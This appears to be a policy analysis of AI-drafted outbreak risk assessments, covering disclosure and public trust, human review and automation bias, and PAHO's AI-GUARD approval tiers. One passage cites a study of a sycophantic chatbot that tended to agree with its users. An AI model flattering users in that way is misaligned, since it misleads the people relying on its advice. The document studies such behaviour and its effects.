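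Matching responsibility to control is fairer. The person who signs the advisory should answer for the checks that the authority gave them time and information to make. Senior managers should answer for staffing and the decision to use the system. Contracts can make the developer liable for faults it knew about but didn't disclose. To assign responsibility after an error, the authority needs the model's original draft, the sources the model had and every later edit. Without these records, it can't tell whether the model or a person wrote the wrong number.

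### Public trust and the disclosure of AI use

Loss of public trust was also the chief worry in *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* (Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Zurich and WHO's European office. Between May and July 2024, the study surveyed 54 experts from 27 countries about AI in emergency communication. The experts first answered open questions, and in a second round 34 of them chose the three most important items from lists compiled from those answers.

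| Item | Experts who put it in their top three (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Principle: equity | 20 |
| Principle: transparency | 20 |
| Principle: safety | 18 |
| Principle: accountability | 12 |
| Action: regulatory frameworks | 17 |
| Action: continuous monitoring | 15 |
| Action: human-in-the-loop systems | 9 |
| Action: transparent communication | 4 |

The experts also rated seven possible developments over the next five years. They gave the erosion of public trust the highest score for importance, 4.74 out of 5, and a score of 3.94 for likelihood. They thought AI was more likely to become more proficient, scoring that development 4.35 for likelihood.

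The press release, ReliefWeb's *Responsible AI use can advance risk communication and infodemic management in emergencies*, overstates the study when it describes a "consensus-building process". Mahl and colleagues set no threshold for agreement and call the study exploratory, and almost half of the panel rated their own knowledge of AI as basic. The results are a good guide to what specialists worried about in 2024, but they can't show how the public reacts when an authority uses AI.

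In a December 2024 experiment reported in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real social media posts by the US CDC, on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four. One group saw a label saying that AI had generated the posts, and another saw a label saying that AI had edited them. A third group saw a statement that the CDC had not used AI, and a fourth saw no label. A fifth group also saw no label, but afterwards read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to say so.

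The posts' credibility was high, averaging 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and the AI labels lowered it by 0.18 points. Labels that said "edited" did no better than labels that said "generated". People who learned that the CDC had concealed its use of AI rated the agency's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than people who had seen a label from the start.

Long and colleagues write that disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points, but also that early disclosure didn't affect it. Both can be true if the 0.18 is an average over all three groups that learned about AI. The effect was about zero in two groups and −0.50 in the third, which gives an average of −0.17.

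They also report that people who saw an AI label knew 17% less of the content. This seems to misread their own model, in which the *odds* of a correct answer fell by 17%. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on average, and a 17% fall in the odds from that level leaves about 76%, a loss of three percentage points that is still unwelcome but much less alarming.

Other experiments find smaller effects or none. In the vaping trial, the label "Made with AI" made no significant difference. However, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on how convincing the advertisements were, compared with a WHO label, runs from −0.40 to 0.13, so the trial can't rule out a drop as large as the one for the CDC posts. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults short texts on nutrition that ChatGPT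 had written. For half of them, a note directly below the text named ChatGPT as the author. The note changed none of the ratings, but only 41.5% of the people shown it could say afterwards where the text came from.

By contrast, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, because people saw it as less legitimate. The size of the effect probably depends on the subject, the wording and how visible the label is. None of the CDC, vaping and nutrition studies was about an outbreak, and frightened readers may react differently.

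Labels seem to change people's opinion of a source more than its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. A plain notice that it was AI had no measurable effect. Explicit warnings about its flattery lowered trust slightly but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Disclaimers can also backfire. In an exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took them as a sign that the system was honest. A health authority therefore can't rely on a label to protect the public from a wrong advisory.

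There is still a good case for disclosure. A label lowers a message's credibility by 0.18 points, while being found out for hiding the use of AI lowers trust in the authority by 0.50 points. If a point of credibility and a point of trust are worth the same, hiding the use of AI is better only if the chance of being found out is below 36%. The real threshold is probably lower, since one exposure can damage trust in every later warning. A better reason for disclosure is that people deciding whether to follow a warning are entitled to know how the authority arrived at it.

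How much to disclose is less clear. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health advises health communicators to be specific, because people trust AI-based content more when they know how it was made. But in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, only detailed disclosures lowered trust. Both one-line and detailed disclosures made readers check sources more often, which an honest authority should welcome. A one-line disclosure in the notice, with a link to the details, would fit both the advice and the experiment.

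The law may leave much of the decision about disclosure to the authority. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Many official advisories would qualify for this exemption. The label "made with AI" is not very informative, because it could mean that a model corrected a comma or that it invented the risk level. For the encephalitis cluster, a more useful disclosure, if accurate, would be: "A language model drafted this notice from Tuesday's laboratory results. The provincial epidemiologist checked the figures and set the risk level."

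## What human oversight requires

The provincial epidemiologist's check of the figures is reassuring only if it was likely to catch any mistakes. That depends on how the authority organises the check, starting with what happens if the epidemiologist does nothing.

### Three forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before anyone acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default and a person can intervene within a set time. With a human in command, a person keeps full control of the system and can suspend it at any time.

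Suppose that at 2 a.m. an agent drafts an alert to 50 clinics about the encephalitis cluster, and the draft gives 40 confirmed cases instead of 12.

| Form of oversight | What happens to the alert | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | It waits until the duty epidemiologist approves it | A correct alert would also wait |
| On the loop | It goes out after 30 minutes unless the epidemiologist stops it | The false count reaches the clinics if the epidemiologist is asleep |
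| In command | It goes out unless the health director has already barred the agent from sending alerts | The director doesn't read individual alerts |

The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI use all three terms but define the first more loosely, as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", according to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines say such intervention is often not possible or necessarily desirable. An epidemiologist who slept through the 30 minutes might still count as in the loop under this definition.

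Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop, who must act before the output can take effect, from a person on the loop, who can stop a process that otherwise runs without them. A health authority can move from the first arrangement to the second without noticing. If the software treats half an hour of silence as consent, the epidemiologist is on the loop, even if the button on the screen is still labelled "approve".

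The same product can also combine several forms of oversight. The epidemiologist may have to approve every alert, while the collecting software discards thousands of news reports by default. If the software discards the only report of encephalitis in the neighbouring district, approving alerts won't recover it. Describing the whole product as having a human in the loop would be misleading.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends a human in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. This works well for alerts but less well for discarded reports. Each discarded report is probably noise, so discarding it looks low-risk, but one of them may be the first sign of an outbreak. Staff could read a random sample of discarded reports every day to check whether the filter makes frequent mistakes, although the sample would rarely include a report that was the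 first sign of an outbreak.

Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) generally described a human in the loop as the current default and expected to give systems more freedom over time by moving to a human on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. But a long run of correct outputs can be partly luck, so confidence can easily grow faster than the evidence. Baum and Laux add that supervising from outside may be harder than taking part, because the supervisor has to stay alert to a process they no longer shape.

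### What a reviewer needs

A person who approves every draft without judging it is in the loop but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux write that an overseer needs the right capacities, information and authority. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret, override and disregard its outputs and stay alert to overreliance.

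The duty epidemiologist needs access to the laboratory's table to catch the false count of 40 confirmed cases, because nothing in the draft looks wrong. They also need enough expertise to know why the difference between suspected and confirmed cases matters, and to question why the neighbouring district has reported nothing. A communications officer reviewing the draft could miss both problems.

Human oversight also requires time, which managers control. PAHO's *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), a questionnaire for health authorities considering an AI system, includes a question on whether they can sustain the staff for human oversight. An authority that buys a drafting tool to cut the only post that could review its drafts removes the human review it relies on as a safeguard.

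Independence means the reviewer could reach a judgement without the draft. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician has learned to recognise danger partly from the system's alerts, and may share its blind spots even when overruling it. An epidemiologist who has followed outbreaks only through an agent's summaries for two years could have the same problem.

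Finally, the reviewer needs the power to hold back an alert. An alert may still go out after the reviewing epidemiologist finds an error in it, if the incident manager can overrule the reviewer or if holding it back counts against the reviewer at the next appraisal.

### The argument that human review makes a system safe

Developers and officials often defend these tools by saying that a person reviews every output. Review makes a system safe only if the reviewer has enough time, notices most of the serious errors, and can stop the draft. Reading the draft must also not distort the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer's power to stop a draft depends on each authority's rules, but researchers have tested the other conditions in experiments.

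Most of these experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the output leaves out. Accepting the false count of 40 would be an error of commission, and failing to ask about the neighbouring district because the draft omits it would be an error of omission. The evidence below comes from clinical work, and there seem to be no comparable experiments with outbreak response staff.

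Human oversight requires reviewers to notice errors. The experiment that most resembles reviewing a situation report is by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

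In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a retrieval system built on a language model, and could change their own. Seeing CORA's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The 92 decisions, out of 736, in which CORA was wrong are more informative. By the paper's counts, the physicians had the right answer in 48 of these before they saw CORA's answer, but in only 31, about a third, afterwards. This is similar to the result for the physicians who reviewed replies to patients.

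Human oversight requires reviewers to keep an independent judgement. The fall from 48 to 31 suggests that they can do worse with wrong advice than with none. A larger simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found that incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy below the baseline. The same review reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. This is a concern for outbreak work, where verifying one count may mean telephoning a rural hospital.

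Citations don't necessarily help. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases in which a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Those who thought none did abandoned it in 2 of 25. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the errors with convincing citations may also have been the more plausible ones. But a reviewer could easily make a similar mistake with a link to the hospital's table, which does contain the number 40.

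Training is not a complete answer either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the loss came only from the three faulty cases, it was about 28 points on those cases.

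The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the course made the physicians more resistant. It shows only that the course did not make them immune.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The initial run of correct suggestions is much like a trial period after which a public-health authority might relax its checks.

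A second reader who never sees the AI's output can still make the same mistake as the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared physicians with and without an AI assistant in 260 simulated consultations. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Those who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. With only 13 physicians, the difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

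**Working under time pressure.** In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an image-analysis system (not a language model). The experts abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Under a time limit, this was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the advice. Reviewers in an emergency could therefore make worse mistakes even if they are misled no more often than usual.

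There is also evidence on the other side. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians who had a chatbot's report wrote almost indistinguishable notes from those who did not. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. That is encouraging, but comparing notes doesn't measure what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

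Drafts written by people contain mistakes too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and preferred the AI's version in 25 of 70 cases. In one of those 25, the clinician's version had a significant omission. A fair test of a drafting tool would compare reviewed AI drafts with reviewed human drafts.

A human reviewer may not improve on the model's answers. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians working with AI likewise showed no automatic advantage over AI alone. Outbreak teams still have reason to keep the reviewer, because the important fact about an outbreak may be one that nobody has written down, whereas a written exam question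 usually contains everything needed to answer it. An epidemiologist can, for example, phone the neighbouring hospital and ask whether it can test for encephalitis viruses. Reviewers are probably more useful when they bring in information the model lacked than when they reread the same documents.

It isn't clear how well the clinical figures apply to EOCs. EOC reviewers might catch more errors, because comparing a case count with a table is easier than diagnosing a patient from a short description, and several people may read a situation report before it goes out. But they might also catch fewer. The experiments planted errors in a fifth to a half of the AI's suggestions, and reviewers who find an error only once a month may well look less carefully. The one-third catch rate is therefore a reason for an EOC to be cautious, but it doesn't predict how many errors its own reviewers would catch.

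### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a situation report contains 60 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, and a reviewer catches 70% of the false ones. Each claim then has a 0.6% chance (0.02 × 0.3) of being false and missed by the reviewer. If the errors are independent, the chance that the reviewer misses at least one is 1 − 0.994⁶⁰, or about 30%.

| Share of false claims the reviewer catches | Chance that at least one survives |
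|---|---|
| None (no review) | 70% |
| One-third, as in the two physician experiments | 55% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 11% |

Review is worth doing because, in the example, it cuts the chance that a report contains a false claim from 70% to 30%. But a team that issues a report every eight hours would still send out at least one false claim on about two days out of three.

At two minutes per claim, an epidemiologist would need two hours to check all 60 claims in a report. Three reports a day would take six hours, most of a skilled person's working day. In the 30 minutes before the on-the-loop system sends the alert, the epidemiologist could check only 15 claims.

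Treating errors as independent is a simplification, since a model that misreads one column heading may get ten figures wrong. Errors would then affect fewer reports, but the affected reports would be worse and perhaps easier to spot. A more serious limit is that the 60 claims cover only what is in the draft. If the draft doesn't mention the neighbouring district, a reviewer can check all 60 claims perfectly and still approve a misleading report.

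### The CDC's guidance on research agents

The US CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* advises state, tribal, local and territorial health agencies on "deep research" tools, agents that search the web in several steps and write a report with citations. The advice, which draws on an internal exploratory evaluation in 2025, allows agencies to use these tools for first drafts that inform health advisories and briefings for leaders. A qualified reviewer should verify the sources, facts and conclusions before anyone uses the result, and a person should be accountable for the final product.

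The guidance advises against using the tools for work that needs statistical precision, such as calculating how common a disease is or modelling an outbreak. The same advice applies to work that depends on restricted surveillance databases, exposes sensitive patient information to outside tools, or requires professional judgement, such as clinical guidance. It also applies when a deadline leaves too little time to refine the prompt, verify the output and have an expert review it.

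An assessment of the encephalitis cluster would run into nearly all of these limits. The case counts are in the laboratory's database, the records could identify patients, the case fatality ratio needs careful statistics, and the incident manager may want the answer within the hour. The guidance still allows AI to help with background, such as which viruses cause encephalitis, how they spread and news of other outbreaks. It permits AI-drafted advisories in principle but rules out much of the work needed to produce them during an emergency.

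This limit is sensible but easy to overstep. The guidance lists legal decisions among the unsuitable tasks, yet one of the CDC's own sample prompts asks the tool to decide whether the agency may legally agree to a contract's terms. Staff in a hurry could easily ask it to decide a risk level too.

A supporter of these tools could reply that an authority can prepare before an emergency by writing prompts and templates, testing them on past outbreaks and correcting errors. According to Mexico Business News' *PAHO Releases Guide to Design AI Instructions for Public Health*, PAHO's guide to writing prompts gives similar advice and calls prompts "living protocols" that staff can test and refine. Digital Watch's *PAHO issues new guide on designing AI prompts for public health* reports that PAHO also wants institutions to build prompt libraries. The CDC also suggests supplying templates and saving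 prompts.

The reply is right about the prompts, but verification and expert review are still needed because they concern facts that nobody had in the quiet month. Preparation can make the review much shorter, though. Suppose an expert has already approved the text for 30 of the 60 claims, such as how mosquitoes spread Japanese encephalitis, and code inserts the figures for another 20 from a table that staff have already checked. Reviewing the remaining ten takes 20 minutes.

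Prepared text can be accurate but irrelevant to the outbreak. For example, a paragraph about mosquito nets does not help if the cause turns out to be Nipah virus, which mosquitoes do not spread. The reviewer should therefore first check whether the template fits the outbreak.

### When speed and checking conflict

Delay can cause deaths, but two hours matter less in most epidemics than they seem to in the control room. If cases double every week, a two-hour delay allows them to grow by about 0.8%. That is a small increase to accept for more than halving the chance of publishing a false claim, especially if the outbreak has already been spreading for weeks. After a chemical release, however, people downwind need a warning within minutes, and a short message that experts wrote in advance is probably safer than anything a model drafts on the spot.

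The reviewer is usually the scarcer resource. If the province has one epidemiologist, spending two hours checking a report takes that time away from phoning hospitals or interviewing families.

Checking can also use up the time that machine drafting saves. EpiPlanAgent saved professionals about 23 minutes per plan, but checking 12 claims at two minutes each would take 24. The comparison is a little unfair because handwritten plans also need checking, though their writers have already looked up much of the content. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a similar problem in clinical work, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians.

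Releasing information in stages can reduce the conflict between speed and careful review. Clinics need to know quickly where the cases are, which symptoms to look for and how to send samples. The epidemiologist can check a short alert containing this information in a few minutes and send it while the full report, with its percentages and comparisons, goes through the longer review.

### Comparing designs for review

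Suppose ten of the 60 claims are decisive: if one of them were false, the risk level or the response would change. For the encephalitis cluster, these might include the number of confirmed cases and the claim that the outbreak is limited to one district. The table is based on the same 2% error rate and 70% catch rate, and on the assumption that a second reviewer works independently of the first.

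| Design | Reviewers' time | Chance that a false decisive claim survives | Chance that any false claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 18% | 70% |
| One reviewer, ten decisive claims | 20 minutes | 6% | 66% |
| Two reviewers, ten decisive claims | 40 minutes | 2% | 64% |
| One reviewer, all 60 claims | 2 hours | 6% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, all 60 claims | 4 hours | 2% | 10% |

When time is short, the third design is the best choice, because two people protect the decision better in 40 minutes than one person does in two hours. But most reports will contain a minor error, so the authority should label them as preliminary and correct them later. A second reviewer also helps less than the table indicates if both people tend to miss the same errors, as the physicians in the simulated consultations might have.

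A person should list the claims that the risk assessment depends on, because a model that gets the outbreak wrong may also select the wrong facts as important. The list should include at least one question about what the draft leaves out.

The best evidence that directing attention helps comes from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. As with any automatic check, a green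 light on a wrong figure could also lead a reviewer in an EOC to skip it.

Asking reviewers to make their own assessment first may help keep them independent, but the evidence is mixed. The epidemiologist would read the laboratory table and the hospital's report, then write down a risk level with the main reasons before opening the draft. The physicians who used CORA and the pathology experts had all given their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

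Writing down a risk level before reading the draft has a more reliable benefit, which is that it leaves a record. If the epidemiologist wrote "high" at nine o'clock and signed "moderate" at ten, a colleague can ask what changed. Without the first note, nobody would know that the draft had changed the epidemiologist's mind. Writing a level and a few reasons might take 10 or 15 minutes once the epidemiologist has read the evidence, so it makes sense for risk levels but not for every routine update.

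An authority can plant errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate, which it would otherwise have to guess. Airport security services do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to luggage X-rays. An EOC could insert false claims into copies of old reports and count how many its reviewers find. It would need to insert a fair number, because a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planting errors in live reports would give more realistic results, but for most authorities it isn't worth the risk that reviewers miss one and the authority itself introduces a false statistic.

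Exercises can test conditions that a document check can't, such as the power to refuse. In one drill, the draft could contain the false count of 40 while someone playing the minister's adviser demands the draft within 20 minutes. The organisers would see whether the epidemiologist holds it back and whether the incident manager supports that decision. In another drill, they could remove every mention of the neighbouring district and see whether anyone asks about it. People are more alert when they know they are in a drill, so good results may overstate how well they would do on an ordinary night.

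The argument for rotating staff is that reviewers have limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) as explaining both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate that attention. Someone who has approved 50 good drafts in a row may have little attention left for the next. But rotation can also bring in less experienced people, who were worst at resisting wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, and each handover can lose details, such as which clinic was missing from Tuesday's count. It would be better to rotate experienced staff between reviewing drafts and writing reports by hand, which also maintains their skills. There seem to be no published trials of rotation, exercises or routine planted errors for people who review AI-drafted outbreak reports.

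All of these designs concern the person on shift, who sees one draft at a time. Baum and Laux recommend adding reviewers at other levels of the organisation, who look for patterns across many outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiology example in which a radiologist overrides a single wrong result, while a clinical lead can suspend the tool. In an EOC, one epidemiologist might correct "40 confirmed cases" on Monday and another the same kind of error on Thursday, each assuming it was an isolated mistake. A colleague who reads the week's corrections together could see that the model regularly counts suspected cases as confirmed.

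## Rules for approving and stopping a system

If a model regularly counts suspected cases as confirmed, someone has to decide whether the authority should keep using it. During an outbreak, the people who depend on its drafts are badly placed to decide. The decision is easier if the authority has already set the standards a system must meet before staff use it and the failures that would end its use.

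AI-GUARD, a questionnaire that PAHO and the Inter-American Development Bank published in 2026, covers both approving and stopping a system. It is advisory and doesn't replace legal review or procurement rules.

### Tiers, scores and fixed requirements

Staff first answer seven short questions on topics such as the system's purpose, the people it affects and the evidence that it works. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, and a higher score means that the system needs more oversight. The average scores and a list of triggers place the system in one of three tiers. The table gives the minimum scores, out of 100, that a system needs to proceed.

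| Tier | Typical systems | Public health value | Institutional readiness | Bias safeguards | Assessment expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting, summarising, translation | 50 | 60 | No minimum | 24 months |
| 2 | Surveillance dashboards, risk scores | 60 | 65 | 60 | 18 months |
| 3 | National outbreak detection, resource allocation | 70 | 70 | 70 | 12 months |

Reviewers score each checklist item two points for "yes", one for "partial" and none for "no". Institutional readiness is the average of the percentages for governance, human control and evidence. Public health value is the average of five judgements, such as how clear the problem is and how large the benefit would be.

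The result is "Proceed", a temporary conditional authorisation, or "Reconsider / Redesign". A conditional authorisation names a person responsible for each missing item and sets a deadline of at most 90 days for Tier 2 systems and 60 days for Tier 3. A shorter deadline makes sense for riskier systems, but their gaps usually take longer to close.

Some requirements are absolute. A Tier 3 system fails, whatever its scores, if it lacks any of the following:

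- an evaluation of how well it works for different population groups
- external or independent validation
- a working way for a person to override it
- an owner at senior level
- a plan for continuous monitoring

PAHO works through a hypothetical example in which a health ministry wants a national system to detect outbreaks from patient records, laboratory reports and symptom data. The ministry would use the system to help allocate emergency resources.

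| Score | Calculation | Result | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health value | (85 + 70 + 85 + 80 + 60) / 5 | 76 | 70 |
| Governance | 4 of 8 points | 50 | |
| Human control | 1 of 6 points | 16.7 | |
| Evidence | 2 of 8 points | 25 | |
| Institutional readiness | Average of governance, human control and evidence | 30.6 | 70 |
| Bias safeguards | 2 of 8 points | 25 | 70 |

The purpose is good, but the ministry has no oversight committee, no training programme and no record of when staff override the system. The result is "Reconsider / Redesign". The system would have received this result whatever its scores, because nobody had validated it externally or compared its performance across population groups.

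The absolute requirements matter more when a system is nearly ready. If the ministry fixed everything except the comparison across groups, the system's bias score would rise to 75 and it would meet every threshold, but it would still fail because that comparison is an absolute requirement. This rule is sensible for outbreak detection. If the groups were districts with and without a laboratory, a system that works well on average could still miss most outbreaks in the districts without one.

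However, the absolute requirements could still let a Tier 3 system proceed without human review before decisions, an emergency off switch, a log, training or a list of likely failures. If such a system has a working override, it gets two of the 12 points for human control, or 16.7%. With perfect governance and evidence scores, its institutional readiness is 72.2, which is enough to proceed. Elsewhere in the document, PAHO makes the off switch mandatory in Tier 3, and human review too unless the authority justifies an exception. Reviewers should therefore treat both as absolute requirements.

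The scores are also less exact than they look. The example uses 15 checklist items, while the full Tier 3 checklist has 29. PAHO lists the five parts of public health value but gives no criteria for scoring them. A reviewer who gave each part seven points less would get 69 and reject the system. The list of missing items is more useful to an authority than the totals.

### Reassessment after every update

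In Tier 3, an authority has to repeat the assessment after any update to the underlying model, not only a major one. It also has to do so when the system expands to new areas or the context changes. (The main text only recommends reassessment after major updates. The stricter rule is in an annex.)

The rule is justified because a new version can behave differently on the same report. But a commercial model may change several times a year without the authority knowing. The authority needs a contract that requires notice of every change and, if possible, lets it keep the version it tested. Keeping an old version also carries risk, because the update may fix a security flaw or reduce errors. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of tests after a small update and withhold the system's drafts from officials until it passes.

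The rule on new areas is harder to follow in an emergency. If the encephalitis outbreak spreads to a second province, the authority may have to reassess the system just when staff have the least time. The authority could avoid this by assessing the system for the whole country at the start, including the provinces with the poorest data.

### Which tier does a drafted risk assessment belong in?

PAHO gives drafting with a language model as a standard example of Tier 1, but influencing the allocation of public resources triggers Tier 3. A ministry might send its only mobile laboratory to a province because of a drafted risk assessment, so the tier assigned to a drafting tool can depend on how staff describe it.

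| Question | Described as a drafting aid | Described as an outbreak assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Administrative efficiency (1) | Surveillance or early detection (3) |
| Reason for using AI | Speed and scale (2) | Speed and scale (2) |
| Type of system | Generative AI for limited support (1) | Generative AI for limited support (1) |
| Influence on decisions | None (1) | Influences resource allocation (3) |
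| People affected | Staff only (1) | General population (3) |
| Evidence | Pilot (2) | Pilot (2) |
| Accountability | Owner named, oversight informal (2) | Owner named, oversight informal (2) |

Both columns could describe the same software. The drafting aid has the same scores that PAHO gives to a ministry that writes policy briefs with ChatGPT or Gemini, and they put it in Tier 1. The outbreak assessment tool's average scores point to Tier 2, and the resource trigger then moves it to Tier 3.

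PAHO's rules favour the second description, because staff must choose the answer that reflects the highest level of concern, apply the higher tier when in doubt, and never lower a tier by hand. A model that drafts national risk assessments therefore belongs in Tier 3. WHO's AIM toolkit, which fills in risk assessment templates, would probably belong there too if a ministry used it for a real outbreak.

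This is the right result for a risk assessment, but almost every document in an EOC, including a translated message from a hospital, can influence where resources go. If every translation tool needed a Tier 3 review, staff would probably bypass the procedure.

Limiting what the model does is better than arguing about the tier. The assessment team could set the likelihood, consequences and risk level itself, and use the model only to write the background and tidy the language. This would make a lower tier easier to defend. The software should enforce the limit, for example by locking the model out of the three fields the team sets.

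### Small and poor authorities

PAHO estimates that a Tier 3 assessment takes 25 to 35 minutes. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but not to produce the evidence. The authority needs a formal oversight committee, a legal review, a 24-month cost estimate with a source of funding, and reviewers other than the project's leader and main developers. In a ministry with three epidemiologists and one data specialist, there may be nobody left to review the project.

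Small countries also have few outbreaks to test on. If a system detects 18 of 20 past outbreaks, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it detects 9 of 10 in rural districts, the interval there runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The ministry could complete the required comparison and still not know whether the system works in rural areas.

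Running an open model on local computers can protect confidential data and save on fees, but it adds paperwork. PAHO assigns all of a vendor's duties to an institution that adapts an open model. In Tier 3, the institution must complete the full documentation even before a pilot. However, the model doesn't change until the institution changes it, which makes the rule on updates much easier to follow.

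AI-GUARD is part of PAHO's *Artificial intelligence in Public health Readiness assessment toolkit* (2024), which includes questions on internet connections in health facilities, computing power, trained staff and funding. A country that reports very few trained staff and no funding still faces the same Tier 3 thresholds as a rich one.

Lower thresholds may be justified for the authorities with the fewest analysts. They may gain the most from a system, and rejecting it could leave them with nobody scanning reports. But they also have the fewest people to notice when it is wrong, so lowering every requirement equally would not be sensible.

 

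Every authority should have a named owner, an override, an off switch and a plan for manual work, since these cost little. Independent validation and comparisons between groups are expensive, so neighbouring countries could share them. PAHO allows universities and other countries' health agencies to carry out external reviews, and countries can request technical help. Each country would still need a short local test, since a system that handles French bulletins well may do badly with reports in a local language. Until it has the results of these checks, a small authority can use AI for narrower tasks, such as translation and searching.

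### WHO's rules for its own staff

WHO's internal guidelines deal mainly with how staff use AI, not with whether a particular system is accurate enough. Pujari (2026), in *Responsible AI @ WHO*, announced the second version in January and warned about staff using unvetted public AI tools. This is a danger in an emergency, when an official waiting for an approved tool can paste case records into a free chatbot.

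WHO's AI portal lists examples of permitted uses. The list allows AI for real-time disease surveillance and outbreak detection but forbids tracking individuals without their consent (Pujari, 2026). Staff may use AI translations of official communications externally only after WHO's translation team has reviewed and approved them. A separate entry allows AI to draft public web articles from verified WHO data, but only with attribution and verification (Pujari, 2026).

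Such a list is quick to read, which makes staff more likely to follow it. But the outbreak entry covers everything from a keyword search to a national warning system, and it sets no error rate or date for another review. Another entry mistakenly gives the same sentence about automating procurement as both allowed and forbidden, and only the explanation shows that the ban is on negotiating contracts without human oversight.

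WHO's June 2026 discussion paper for governments recommends impact assessments and technology readiness reviews before deployment, according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*. AI-GUARD could serve as a starting point for both.

### Outbreak assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and outbreak assessment is not among them. The closest entry covers software that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients.

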